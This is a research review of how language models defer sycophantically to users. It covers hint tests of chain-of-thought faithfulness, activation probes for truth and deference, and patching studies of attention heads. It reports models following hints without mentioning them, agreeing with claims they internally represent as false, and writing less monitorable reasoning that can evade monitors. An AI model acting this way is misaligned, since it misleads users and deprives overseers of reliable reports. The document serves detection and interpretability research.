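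The questions may have made omissions easy. Anthropic points out that they weren't hard enough to require written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write down the considerations that decide its answer, because it could not reach the answer otherwise.

### Newer models and correct hints

Anthropic's documentation for several later Claude models described the hint test as no longer informative because those models rarely followed hints. A 2026 rerun of the experiment on ten Claude models and twenty others found that all thirty still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a wrong answer suggested by the user had almost no effect, while what looked like leaked grading code had the largest effect. When a black square marked the right answer in a series of examples and then marked a wrong one, the model chose the wrong answer 24 per cent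 of the time.

Every model also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a typical gap of 34 percentage points in the corrected score. However, a correct hint can produce a switch only on a question the model first got wrong, and models sometimes correct such answers without a hint. Claude Opus 4.1 answered about 31 per cent of these questions correctly when asked again with no hint. The chance correction misses most of these recoveries because it assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options, when they favour the right answer. Dropping every question that a model ever got right without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points, but it remained in all thirty models.

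The samples for correct hints were small, with as few as 11 questions for some models, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. One likely explanation is that a model following a correct hint can find a sound argument for the answer and does not need to cite the hint. Such an argument is harder to find when the hint is wrong, so the hint may be the best reason the model has.

If so, written reasoning is least informative when the user is right and the model agrees. The experiment cannot measure the hardest version of this case, such as the subtraction example, because it keeps only answers that changed.

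Judges also disagree about what counts as relying on a hint. In one transcript, DeepSeek R1 worked through a contract law question and reached option B, but it also noted that data attached to the question gave B as the answer and that it should go along with this. Claude 3 Opus judged that the reasoning relied on the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway and that the hint only confirmed it. The answer has two possible causes, and the transcript doesn't show how much each contributed.

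These disagreements affect the main results. The rerun did not reproduce the original results for R1, which followed wrong hints far less often than before. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1 also appeared to acknowledge a much larger share of the hints it followed. Claude 3 Opus, a judge from nearer the time of the first study, gave a score close to the published 39 per cent, so that figure depends partly on which model did the judging.

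Comparing the newest models is even harder because many of their developers publish only a summary of the reasoning. This is true of all the GPT and Gemini models in the rerun and of recent Claude models such as Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, while GPT-5 had mentioned them fairly often. Some of that decline may be real, but a summary can also omit a mention that was in the full text.

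### Whether an omission is unfaithful

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still contain steps that helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A transformer computes in parallel across many components, and a short text in ordinary language has to leave most of that computation out. On their view, the hint may be among the omissions, and the written steps may still be accurate.

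Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, two versions of Llama 3 and one of Gemma 3, with hints from a professor, data attached to the question, and black squares beside an option. At least 80 per cent of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the usual score, without a correction for chance. They then examined those chains with other methods.

One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. With the professor's hint, the answer changed for roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful chains from the smaller Llama model, and generally for fewer than 20 per cent from the other two models. Another test trained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For the smaller Llama, at least half of the chains that could be examined contained a step that affected the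 answer. This test is generous, however, because it counts a whole chain as faithful if any single step affects the answer.

They also sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint. If n sampled replies switched to the hint and c of those mention it, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's hint and k = 16, Gemma came close to 90 per cent, while the two Llama models stayed below 50. For the other two kinds of hint, the score barely rose with k. Zaman and Srivastava take a rising score as a sign of incompleteness, since a larger budget gives the model more opportunities to report the hint.

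The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. If each reply independently had a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 replies would mention it about 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Nine in ten replies would still omit it, and a user normally sees only one. The measure does show that the model can sometimes report the hint, so an investigator who can sample many replies should read more than one.

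The best evidence for their position comes from a test that separates two routes from the hint to the answer. The hint might affect the answer directly, or it might change the written reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let "old reasoning" be what the model wrote without the hint, "new reasoning" what it wrote with the hint, and p the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over the questions,

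direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

To measure the indirect effect, they took reasoning that the model had written under the hint's influence but that never mentioned the hint, and pasted it into a prompt without the hint. When the reasoning had been written under the professor's hint, adding it raised the probability of the hinted answer for every model and dataset they tested. The reasoning worked partly by making the other options less likely. The direct effect was generally larger for the hint in the attached data, which simply states the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares.

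So the written reasoning was a cause of the answer, not a justification added after the model had decided, and in that respect Zaman and Srivastava are right that the hint test understates its role. But someone who wants a second opinion also needs to know what shaped the reasoning. If a user's belief leads a model to write a one-sided argument, and the argument leads it to agree, the text accurately shows the last part of the process but leaves out the user's influence. That omission is as damaging as a false explanation when someone is judging whether the agreement is independent.

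Some evidence also suggests that the missing information is inside the model. Zaman and Srivastava applied the logit lens to reasoning that never used words such as "professor", and found hint-related words among the top five candidates at some layers. These words tended to appear just before the model gave its answer, when it changed direction with a word like "however", and at the start of numbered steps. The lens shows only that the information was present at those points, but this suggests that examining the activations could reveal information missing from the text.

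### Many small nudges

When a chain of thought omits a hint that influenced the answer, the model may have settled on the user's answer first and then written reasoning to hide that. Another explanation is that the model never planned to hide anything. As it writes its reasoning, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to raise, how to interpret it and whether to return to an earlier step. The hint slightly changes the probabilities at each choice, and the changes add up. The model doesn't mention the hint because doing so wouldn't help it solve the problem.

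A hint can change a model's answer by slightly shifting many judgments, none of which would look odd to a reader. For example, a model that makes 25 independent judgments, each equally likely to favour A or B, and answers with the majority will answer B half the time. If a hint raises the chance of favouring B to 60 per cent in every judgment, the model will answer B about 85 per cent of the time.

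Researchers tested this account on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They took chains of thought that had reached a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, cut each one off at various points, and pasted the opening part into a prompt without the hint. The model continued each opening 100 times. In general, the more of the original reasoning they included, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, which is consistent with the hint's influence building up along the way.

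This supports a gradual effect in one fairly small model, on questions chosen because the hint had worked. It doesn't show that a hint's effect on each sentence is always small, and the researchers had not systematically tested their guess that a hint typically raises a sentence's probability from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent. It also doesn't rule out more deliberate cases. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a user's suggested answer to a cosine problem, and other researchers have looked for motivated reasoning by training probes on activations.

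Reasoning nudged by a hint is hard to spot by reading it. In informal tests, other models often accepted the flawed logic, including leading models that could easily answer the same question on their own. Hinted reasoning contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", and a classifier that used only word counts distinguished hinted from unhinted chains with 65 to 75 per cent accuracy. Guessing would presumably be right about half the time, so the word counts do differ, but not enough to judge a single reply reliably.

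When someone asks whether two drugs are safe to combine, a nudge might mean that the model mentions a reassuring trial but omits a warning, though every sentence could be true. A tester can check for this by running the reversal test and comparing which facts the model raises as well as its final answers. Researchers have found a similar pattern in hiring, where a candidate's gender and ethnicity affected how often a model called them too senior for a mid-level role. The remark seemed reasonable in any single assessment, and the bias became visible only across many assessments.

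Under the nudging account, there is a limit to what a model can hide. To favour a sentence because it serves an unstated aim, the model has to work out that it serves the aim without writing that reasoning down. This is easy when the aim is to end at option C, but it would be much harder with a plan that has many dependent steps, if the model needs to write to think the plan through.

### Models that need to write less

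*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the chain of thought. As models get better at this, there are fewer tasks on which they have to write down what decided their answer.

Lindsey also cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which in these tests means that it contains less evidence of misbehaviour when the model misbehaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers ordinary conditions separately from adversarial ones, which include tests of whether the model can control what its reasoning contains and whether it can evade a monitor. Neither company's finding is specifically about sycophancy, but a model that writes down less of what drives its misconduct may well also write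 down less about why it agrees with a user.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes of this trend at OpenAI. They measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well models can control what they write in one. Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

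AISI likewise warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The concern has already changed research priorities at Anthropic. Lindsey writes that it is now more urgent to monitor a model's activations directly, since more of the model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text.

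## Probes that read truth and deference from activations

A model's activations may show why it agreed with a user even when its written reasoning does not. Researchers most often look for this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. The two most important properties to probe for here are whether the model represents a claim as true and whether it is deferring to the user.

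### How to build a probe

Suppose we want a probe that detects true claims. There are four steps:

1. Write prompts with known labels, such as "18 − 12 = 6. Is this correct?" (true, y = 1) and "18 − 12 = 5. Is this correct?" (false, y = 0).
2. Run each prompt through the model and save the activation h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token before the model answers.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from h.
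4. Test it on prompts that played no part in the fitting.

The logistic regression gives the probability that the claim is true:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, and the number b shifts the result up or down. Fitting leaves the language model unchanged and chooses the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

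Testing the probe on new prompts is essential because a probe on vectors with 4,000 entries has 4,001 adjustable numbers. It can almost always separate 500 training examples perfectly, even with random labels. All versions of a question should also be in the same set, either training or test, or the probe can score well by recognising the question.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three false claims scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false claim, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one of 0.8, because reversing the scores turns one into the other. AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are,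 so a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when positive cases are rare.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) shows how these checks can change a conclusion. It looked for a direction in the activations of a Qwen and a Llama model that would predict, before the reply, whether the model would give in to a user's objection, and found none strong enough to be usable. The same procedure detected whether the user had objected with an AUROC of 1.000, so it could find a clear direction where one existed. The paper also demonstrates overfitting and recommends scepticism about directions checked only on their training examples. Larger models, non-linear probes or other positions in the network might still give a better result.

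### What a high score shows

A high score on new prompts shows that the probe can read information about the property from activations at that layer and token, but not that the model used that information. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to identify which option a hint had pointed to, using activations from the end of chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. For Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the probes were right more than 86 per cent of the time in every setting, compared with 20 or 25 per cent for guessing. They remained accurate even when the model had rejected the hint.

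A probe can also succeed by detecting something else that correlates with its label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds its sycophancy examples in pairs that share the same pressure from the user and the same agreeing reply. Only the truth of the user's claim differs, and the example with the false claim counts as sycophantic. This stops a probe from relying on the user's tone or the wording of the reply. But a probe that only detected false claims would get every pair right, so a high score wouldn't show that it had detected deference.

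Probes may also use wording as a shortcut. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) used persona prompts to put Gemma 2 9B into different modes of sycophancy, then trained a probe to tell the modes apart. When the researchers removed the personas and trained new probes on the scenarios alone, the modes were still almost perfectly separable. The persona text therefore can't be the only thing that distinguishes the modes, but scenarios that elicit different modes may also differ in wording.

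### Comparing a neutral judgment with an explanation under pressure

A truth probe might expose deference by showing that a model represents an answer as wrong and then argues for it. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) turns this idea into a score.

They began by learning a truth direction. For each question, they put the right answer and a wrong one into separate neutral prompts, which asked whether the claim was correct, "Yes or No". They took the activation at the last token and passed it through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A logistic regression on these features, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then learned to separate true claims from false ones. Dividing its weights by their length gives the truth direction:

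v = w / ‖w‖

Next, they told the model that the user thought the wrong answer was right. The model had to explain in a few sentences whether the user was correct and finish with a one-line verdict. This gave two scores for each question:

T = v · z_neutral

F = v · z_explanation

Here z_neutral holds the features for the neutral prompt that states the right answer, and z_explanation holds the average features over the model's whole reply to the user. Shiromani and colleagues rescaled the features before multiplying, then rescaled T and F so that each had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the questions. The hypocrisy gap is the difference:

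H = T − F

For example, if T is 1.2 and F is −0.8, H is 2.0. A large gap means the activations were more aligned with the truth direction when the model judged the claim neutrally than when it replied to the user.

If the method works, H should be higher when the model endorses the user's wrong answer. The baseline was how much more probable the model made the verdict "user is correct" than "user is incorrect" before it wrote any explanation.

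| AUROC for detecting agreement | Gemma 2B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypocrisy gap, H** | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| **Baseline** | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| **Baseline, sign reversed** | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **Explanation score alone, −F** | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Shiromani and colleagues report that H consistently outperforms the baseline. But a baseline that scores below 0.5 is still informative, because its sign can be reversed. Allowing for this, H has no real advantage on Qwen, a moderate one on Gemma and a small one on Llama. On Qwen, the reversed baseline does as well as H, and the 5–95 per cent interval for H (0.49 to 0.61) includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. To use the reversed baseline fairly, one would have to choose its sign on separate examples, especially since the direction is odd. Gemma agreed with the user more often when it had initially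 given the agreeing verdict a lower relative probability.

A bigger problem is that −F alone, shown in the last row of the table, detects sycophancy better than H on both Gemma and Llama. H subtracts F, so a low F is supposed to indicate sycophancy. Adding T, which is meant to capture what the model represents as true, made detection slightly worse. Most of the signal therefore comes from the reply, whose activations look less aligned with the truth direction when it endorses a falsehood. F also averages over the whole reply, including the line that states the verdict, so it partly measures the outcome it is supposed to detect.

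The truth direction is ambiguous too. Just before answering a neutral prompt, the model is usually about to write "Yes" if the claim is true and "No" if it is false, so the regression may have learned to predict the next word as well as, or instead of, whether the claim is true. Shiromani and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could reflect the prompt template.

Results also depend heavily on the autoencoder. With autoencoders trained from scratch on the task, H scored about 0.53 on each of three models. With pretrained autoencoders that the researchers adapted to the sycophancy data, it reached 0.96 on Gemma 7B and 0.94 on Mistral 7B. The researchers caution that the adapted autoencoders may not do as well on other tasks. All the users in the experiment were wrong, so even the high scores don't show whether the method could explain agreement with a user who is right.

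### When deference forms

Probes can also help show whether a model settles on the user's answer before it writes anything or moves towards that answer as it reasons.

Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for individual sentences that commit a reasoning model to a user's wrong answer. They used school science questions that each model usually answered correctly, and put them at the end of conversations in which the user had expressed doubts or told a personal story. They then cut each chain of thought at every sentence boundary and had the model finish it 20 times from there. The importance of a sentence is the drop in accuracy when the opening includes it:

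importance of sentence k = (accuracy after k − 1 sentences) − (accuracy after k sentences)

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if accuracy drops by at least 50 percentage points. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed a grandmother's village, then suggested tidal waves and sedimentation as the answer to a question about plate boundaries. The model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until its fifth sentence cited the tsunami and leaned towards the user's suggestion. The logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the suggested answer's probability then fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

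The study used more than 200,000 of these completions. Linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence could distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the right answer. Across four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the probes' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each class) was 74 to 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

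Separate probes tracked the signal over time. Their accuracy was 55 to 68 per cent at the last token of the prompt and rose to between 73 and 78 per cent at the anchor. Duszenko and colleagues describe the prompt figures as close to chance and conclude that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and isn't already encoded in the prompt. The rise supports a build-up, but the prompt figures don't rule out some earlier encoding. The figure for the Llama-based model, 55 per cent, is near chance, but those for Falcon and the smaller Qwen model are 67 and 68 per cent.

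The words of the chain of thought might contain the same signal, so the researchers also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. On the Llama-based model, the activation probe scored 15.2 percentage points higher than this classifier, so the activations contained information that the word counts missed. On Falcon, the word-frequency classifier scored 8.7 points higher than the probe. An earlier version of the paper, by Duszenko (2026) alone, also reports a near tie for the larger Qwen model. Falcon combines a transformer with another kind of network, and the researchers suggest that it stores the signal in parts they didn't probe. They haven't tested this, and their Falcon results conflict. One analysis uses layer 34 as the best layer, while another gives that layer a score of exactly 50 per cent.

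The number of anchors is also hard to reconcile with their definition. For the Llama-based model, the paper counts 1,462 sycophantic anchors, but only about 140 chains contained a strong anchor of any kind. Those chains would need to average more than ten accuracy drops of at least 50 points each, in chains that average about 20 sentences. Accuracy can't drop that far three times without recovering in between, so the labels may not measure quite what they are meant to.

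Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied timing without training a probe for deference. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that applies a learned correction to each layer, Wh + b, so that the readout better matches the model's final output. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, they measured

ΔL = logit(the model's answer without a suggestion) − logit(the suggested answer)

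A negative ΔL means the activation favours the suggestion, which came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". In both cases, ΔL at the last layer was already negative before the model wrote its first token. Telling the model to reason step by step made ΔL less negative, even before the model had written any reasoning.

Feng and colleagues then divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and measured ΔL at each. The lean towards the suggested answer grew during reasoning when the model ended with that answer, and reversed when reasoning led the model back to its original answer. They conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. However, they had sorted the chains by the answers the model gave with and without reasoning, which largely determines where ΔL starts and ends. For example, ΔL almost has to move from negative to positive in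 a chain from the "corrected by reasoning" group.

How often the final answer changed is better evidence. When Qwen 2.5 7B had a correct answer and the user suggested a wrong one, it switched 38 per cent of the time if it answered directly and 8 per cent if it reasoned first. Some of this drop may come from the instruction to reason, since that alone weakens the lean towards the user's suggestion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched more often when it reasoned first, with the rate rising from 8 to 17 per cent. Most reasoning chains in which the model returned to the correct answer never mentioned the suggestion.

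These studies suggest that a prompt can make a model initially lean toward an answer, and that the model's reasoning then strengthens or reverses that leaning. Something similar may happen within a single pass through the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that the information behind a sycophantic answer starts reaching the last token around layer 12, while the model starts to retrieve an answer only at layer 17.

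### Telling deference from independent agreement

Most of these experiments compare a model that follows a wrong suggestion with one that resists it. But a person who receives an agreeing reply needs to know whether the model would have agreed without the suggestion. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using exam questions with hints and chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. Probes could predict early in the reasoning whether the model would follow the hint. At the end, they could detect whether an answer that matched the hint had depended on it.

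Mirtaheri and Belkin ran a larger version with Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of questions. They asked each question without a hint and then once with a hint for every option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already placed in the model's mouth, or a tag in the question's formatting. Comparing the answers gives three main cases, shown here for a hint that points to B:

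| | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivated** | A | B |
| **Aligned** | B | B |
| **Resistant** | A | A |

Motivated and aligned replies both end in B, so a reader can't tell them apart by the final answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained non-linear probes to distinguish them, and compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, which read the full chain of thought and judged whether the hint had determined the answer. Probes that read activations at the end of the reasoning beat GPT-5 nano on all three models, though by less on Llama. Probes that read activations before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the full chain of thought. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

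The early probes also had to separate motivated cases from both of the others, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. This fits the above-chance results at the end of the prompt in *Sycophantic Anchors*, although the two studies used different kinds of probe to predict different things. Models give in more often on questions where their own answers vary, so a probe could predict many switches in advance by detecting uncertainty, even if the model had not yet chosen its answer.

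Probes also detect the hint better at some points in the reasoning than at others. On exam questions with an expert's hint, a probe at layer 20 of Qwen identified the hinted option 99 per cent of the time at the start of the chain of thought. Its accuracy fell almost to the guessing rate of 25 per cent in the middle and rose to 95 per cent near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

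These are the most relevant probe results for explaining why a model agreed, but the probes may not be detecting the hint's influence. In the aligned cases, the hint names the option the model chooses without a hint, while in the motivated cases it names a different one. A probe could therefore separate the two by detecting only how plausible the model finds the hinted option. The aligned label is also based on the model's answer without a hint, so the model may still have copied the hint when it was given one.

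The same data would allow a stricter test. Researchers could keep only the prompts where the hint names the correct answer and the model also answers correctly without a hint, then label each question by whether the model follows hints that name wrong options. In the subtraction example, the probe would read the prompt where the user says 6, and the label would record whether the model switches to 5 when the user says 5. A probe couldn't pass this test by detecting false claims, because the user is right in every prompt it reads. It could still pass by detecting hard questions, so the two groups of questions would need to be equally difficult.

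### Whether truth and deference share a direction

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested how closely deferring to a user is related to following the truth. If one were simply the opposite of the other, a good truth probe could detect both. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and then had the user object, with a line such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They used probes to detect replies in which the model abandoned a correct answer.

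On Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6 per cent accurate, but it may have been detecting apologies. Replies in which the model gives in often begin with an apology or tell the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!", and a probe that reads an activation after such an opening could do very well from the wording alone. The paper doesn't specify which token the probes read. When attention heads were probed individually, only a small group, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy.

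Genadi and colleagues then compared their sycophancy directions with "truthful" directions that Kenneth Li and colleagues had identified in earlier work. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If giving in were simply the reverse of telling the truth, the cosine would be close to −1. The average across heads was −0.22, which suggests a real but weak opposition, since two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero. The two properties shared only 32 per cent of their 32 most informative heads. Steering the model along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate without making it much less likely to give in.

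Two probes trained on different data can have a low cosine similarity even when they detect the same information, because several parts of an activation may carry that information and each probe can rely on different parts. Testing a probe on another type of example gives more direct evidence of whether it has found something general.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran this test on two types of sycophancy. In the factual type, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In the opinion type, it takes a neutral position and then endorses the user's view. For each model and type, they collected 500 replies that gave in and 500 that didn't. They drew the user's objections from the same ten phrases and balanced the length of the conversations. These are the AUROCs of their linear probes:

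| Training examples → test examples | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual → factual** | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| **Factual → opinion** | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| **Opinion → opinion** | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| **Opinion → factual** | 0.87 | 0.70 |

On Gemma, a probe trained on sycophancy about either facts or opinions works nearly as well on the other type. On Llama, it loses much of its performance. The directions for the two types, computed from average activations, are also similar on Gemma (cosine +0.84) but not on Llama (−0.11). A probe trained on factual questions would therefore detect sycophancy about opinions reasonably well in Gemma but poorly in Llama.

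Training on both types solves this practical problem. On Llama, a single probe trained on a mixture of the two reached 0.92 on each. Llama may still represent the two types differently, because a probe can detect two properties that lie along separate directions by adding those directions together.

Baez and colleagues apply their probes to activations at the end of the finished reply, when the model has already visibly given in or held its position. A careful reader could often classify the same replies from their text. The probes show how a model represents a reply that defers, which may differ from how it represents the user's influence while still choosing an answer.

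Deference may not have a representation of its own. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that deferring to users and updating on other sources in the prompt use overlapping weights. A probe that appears to detect deference might then also respond when a model sensibly accepts an answer from a reference work. To test this, researchers would need to include such cases among the negative examples, but the pairs of agreeing and resisting replies in most of these experiments don't contain any.

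## Changing activations to find what drives agreement

Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?", and the model answers "Sydney". A probe might find that the model's activations represent both the user's claim and the fact that it is false. If either of these caused the reply, the reply would have been different without it. We can test this directly by changing the activations that represent it and letting the model finish its answer.

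Rewriting the prompt is also an intervention, but it can change everything the model computes afterwards. Researchers can find which parts of the computation carried the user's influence by keeping the prompt the same and changing one activation.

### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ only in what the researchers want to study. Here the plain prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the opinion prompt adds the user's claim. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" to the first and "Sydney" to the second. The experiment has four steps:

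1. Run the plain prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the opinion prompt normally.
3. Run the opinion prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the one from the plain run. The later layers continue from the replacement.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards Canberra.

The usual measure compares the logits of the two answers:

D = logit(Canberra) − logit(Sydney)

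recovery = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion)

If D is 4 with the plain prompt, −2 with the opinion prompt and 1 after the swap, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the swap did not change D, and 1 means it restored D to its value with the plain prompt.

High recovery shows that the effect of the user's claim passed through that activation, but it doesn't show what the activation represented. At the last token of the last layer, the swap always restores the plain answer, because the model computes its answer directly from that activation. Even at an earlier layer, the swap might work by removing the user's claim or by bringing in "Canberra" from the other run.

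*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a control to separate these possibilities. Suppose our question is multiple-choice, with Canberra as option A and Sydney as option B. The control prompt contains no opinion but swaps the two letters, so the correct reply is now "B". Components that matter in this comparison handle answers in general, while those that matter only when the user has stated a view are more likely to carry that view.

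In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, an attention head's effect in one comparison closely predicted its effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85). In the earlier layers the correlation was 0.26, and some heads mattered only when the prompt included an opinion. Switching off a small set of these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophancy and barely changed accuracy on plain prompts. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

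These heads do more than copy the user's words. When the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by saying "the lightest element" instead of "hydrogen", eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. In our example, if the user said "the city with the famous opera house", the same heads would probably carry the suggestion.

### A late change in the answer

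Wang and colleagues used patching to test an account they had built with the logit lens. The lens had shown Llama 3.1 8B turning towards the user's wrong option at around layer 19. They then measured how much the opinion changed the lens's predictions as a whole, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities the lens gives to token x without and with the opinion. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. It stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only after the preference had shifted. Wang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy has two stages, a late shift in output preference followed by a deeper change in representation.

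The evidence for a second, deeper stage is weak, because both measurements come from the lens, which can miss changes that don't yet affect the predicted words. The patching results above suggest an earlier change of this kind, since the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the answer does.

Wang and colleagues ran the patching test at the layer where they judged the divergence to be greatest, which was layer 32, the last in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing the model's activation there with the one from the plain run cut sycophancy by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 per cent. But a swap that late replaces a nearly finished answer, so it would probably work whichever layer the deference began in.

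They also tried to explain why the user's claimed expertise made almost no difference to the seven models they tested. At layer 32, Llama's activations for beginner, intermediate and advanced users largely overlapped, with cosine similarities between the group averages of 0.90 to 0.997. They conclude that claimed expertise has almost no effect because the models don't encode it.

That conclusion doesn't extend to other models and prompts. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models medical questions, followed by a hint that a person of a stated rank thought a wrong option was right. When that person was a board-certified physician, accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly fell to 15 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 29 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 34 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. The same hint from a first-year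 student had almost no effect. Guo and colleagues found that several larger models also deferred to users more often when they claimed to be experts.

Differences in the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues had users describe their own expertise before the question, while Joswin and colleagues attributed the hint to someone else and put it after the question. Wang and colleagues also found that "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "they believe", by 13.6 per cent on average, so small differences in framing matter.

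### Following a connection and switching off heads

An attention head's output can affect every later layer, so if patching one head brings back "Canberra", we still don't know how its influence reached the answer. Path patching tests one connection at a time. For example, an early head might bring the user's claim to the last token, where a later head uses it to select an answer. Researchers replace the early head's output only where the later head reads it, and keep everything else as it was in the opinion run. If the model now favours Canberra, some of the claim's influence travelled along that connection. To measure the early head's direct effect on the answer, researchers can instead patch its connection to the final logits.

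*From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used path patching on Llama 2 models and found that only a small fraction of attention heads had a large effect on sycophantic answers. This shows which heads influence these answers, but not whether the model needs those heads to produce them.

Ablation tests this by taking a component out. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many prompts, which disturbs the later layers less. They can also remove a single direction d from the residual stream and leave the rest. If d has length 1, this projection ablation is

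h′ = h − (h · d)d

If the model answers "Canberra" when a head is turned off, the head was needed for "Sydney" on that prompt. If the model still answers "Sydney", the head may be irrelevant, or another component may have had the same effect.

### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) combined these methods to test whether models that agree with a false claim miss the error or notice it and agree anyway. The study covered twelve open models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one task, the user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?". In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, with no user opinion in the prompt.

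For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their average output differed between true and false claims, and kept the top √N of a model's N heads. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list holds 15. The two tasks' lists shared 13 heads, while two random lists of that length would share about one (15²/208). Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40 to 87 per cent, with a median of 67.

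Setting Gemma-2-2B's shared heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while the model's accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70 per cent. Path patching showed that the same connections mattered in both tasks, with a correlation of 0.993 across 275 connections. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway.

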